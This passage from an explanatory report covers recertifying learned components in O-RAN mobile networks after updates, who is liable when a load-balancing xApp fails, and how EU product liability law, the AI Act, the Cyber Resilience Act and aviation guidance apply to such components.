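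That protection fails if the developer hasn't noticed the assumption. A developer who never considered bandwidth might describe the scope as "city cells". The operator's engineers can still spot the problem from the training data entry, which shows that the model was not trained on any 20 MHz cells.

The descriptor for a memory module such as RAN Cortex would also need to include the version of its store, the source of its cases and the rule for adding new ones. Otherwise, two operators could have the same descriptor for modules that make different decisions.

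### Which changes void a result

A test result applies only to the versions tested. The O-RAN ALLIANCE publishes specifications three times a year, according to its *Inside O-RAN Specification Development*, and its *Statements and Announcements* (2026) page lists 66 new or updated documents in the July 2026 round. An old certificate may not describe the version an operator is now running.

GCOT says that certification programmes should not treat past certificates as static. Major updates to software, firmware or computing hardware may require recertification, it says, and the risk and the use case should determine which tests to repeat. The size of an update to a learned component is a poor guide to its risk, because new weights can reverse many decisions without any change to the code.

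The next table applies GCOT's principle to learned components. It follows from what each test measures and is not an O-RAN rule.

| Change | Results that should still hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in a model of the same size | Conformance and interoperability, and usually delay | Safety limits, robustness and conflicts |
| New cases in a memory | Conformance and interoperability | The same three, and delay if the store has grown |
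| New base-station software | The xApp's own conformance | Interoperability, delay and behaviour |
| Another application on the controller | Conformance, interoperability and behaviour when alone | Conflicts, and delay if the two share a processor |
| A product's move to a new interface version | Results for the old version | Conformance and interoperability |

An xApp's developer may not know when a vendor changes the base-station software. If the vendor starts calculating load as a share of all slots instead of downlink slots, the xApp may send phones to full cells, even though its files still match the certified version.

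The operator has to know which versions are running, including the model's, to decide which results still apply. A laboratory could include in its report a digital fingerprint of the weights and stored cases, which is a short code that is computed from those files and changes if they do. The operator could then compare it with the fingerprint of the running copy.

Chih-Lin I and colleagues see a role for professional test houses in repeating tests after model updates. That could work for a model that changes every few months, but a memory that adds cases every night would change too fast unless the operator froze it between tests.

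### Who answers for a failure

Subscribers on the overloaded cell will complain to the operator, and the regulator may too. An O-RAN certificate doesn't shift responsibility away from the operator, since the O-RAN Alliance tells operators to do their own testing. Whether the operator can recover its costs from a supplier depends mainly on their contract.

In the example, the xApp's developer could argue that the operator used the xApp outside its declared scope. If the base station's load figures had also changed, the operator could blame the vendor for not announcing the change. A contract could refer to the descriptor and make the developer answerable for failures within the declared scope on tested versions, the operator for use outside that scope, and the vendor for unannounced changes to measurements. To apply such terms, the parties would need logs of the inputs, versions and commands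 at the time of the failure.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive separately allows people to claim compensation for injury or damage to private property without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective. The supplier of a memory module may therefore be responsible for cases the module stored after it was sold. The directive doesn't compensate an operator for lost revenue, and slow downloads on an overloaded cell would not count as damage.

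### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. One high-risk category is AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks.

A recital in the Act describes these safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An xApp that balances load or saves energy doesn't fit this description, so it is probably not high-risk. But the Act's general definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers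 health or safety, so a supplier whose component reserves capacity for emergency calls would find it harder to argue that the rules don't apply.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Suppliers should check the amended text for the date that now applies.

The Cyber Resilience Act is much more likely to cover an ordinary optimiser. It applies to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, including an xApp that a company sells in the EU. An operator that writes an xApp purely for its own use doesn't place it on the market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. They include setting secure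 defaults and providing security updates, normally for at least five years.

Some products, including network management systems, face stricter assessment, and a controller or its applications might fall into that group depending on their main function. The Act also requires products to minimise their negative impact on services that other devices or networks provide. This requirement concerns cybersecurity risks, so a secure xApp that overloads a cell through a poor load-balancing policy could probably still comply.

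### How aviation treats learned components

Aviation regulators demand stronger evidence where a failure could cause greater harm. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate. Developers must then show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and the system must be monitored to detect when it leaves them. Under this process, the developer in the load-balancing example would have had to decide whether 20 MHz cells were within scope and, if so, include them in the data.

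The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and it is written for models that stop learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also separates systems that continue to learn in service from those that have finished learning. A memory module that adds cases every night would belong to the first group, and one with a frozen store would belong to the second.

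Most radio optimisers don't need as much proof as an aircraft, because their failures usually just slow a download. But a component that could block emergency calls deserves stricter tests than one that moves video traffic between cells. O-RAN conformance tests don't reflect this difference, because they depend on the interface a product uses and not on the harm it could do.
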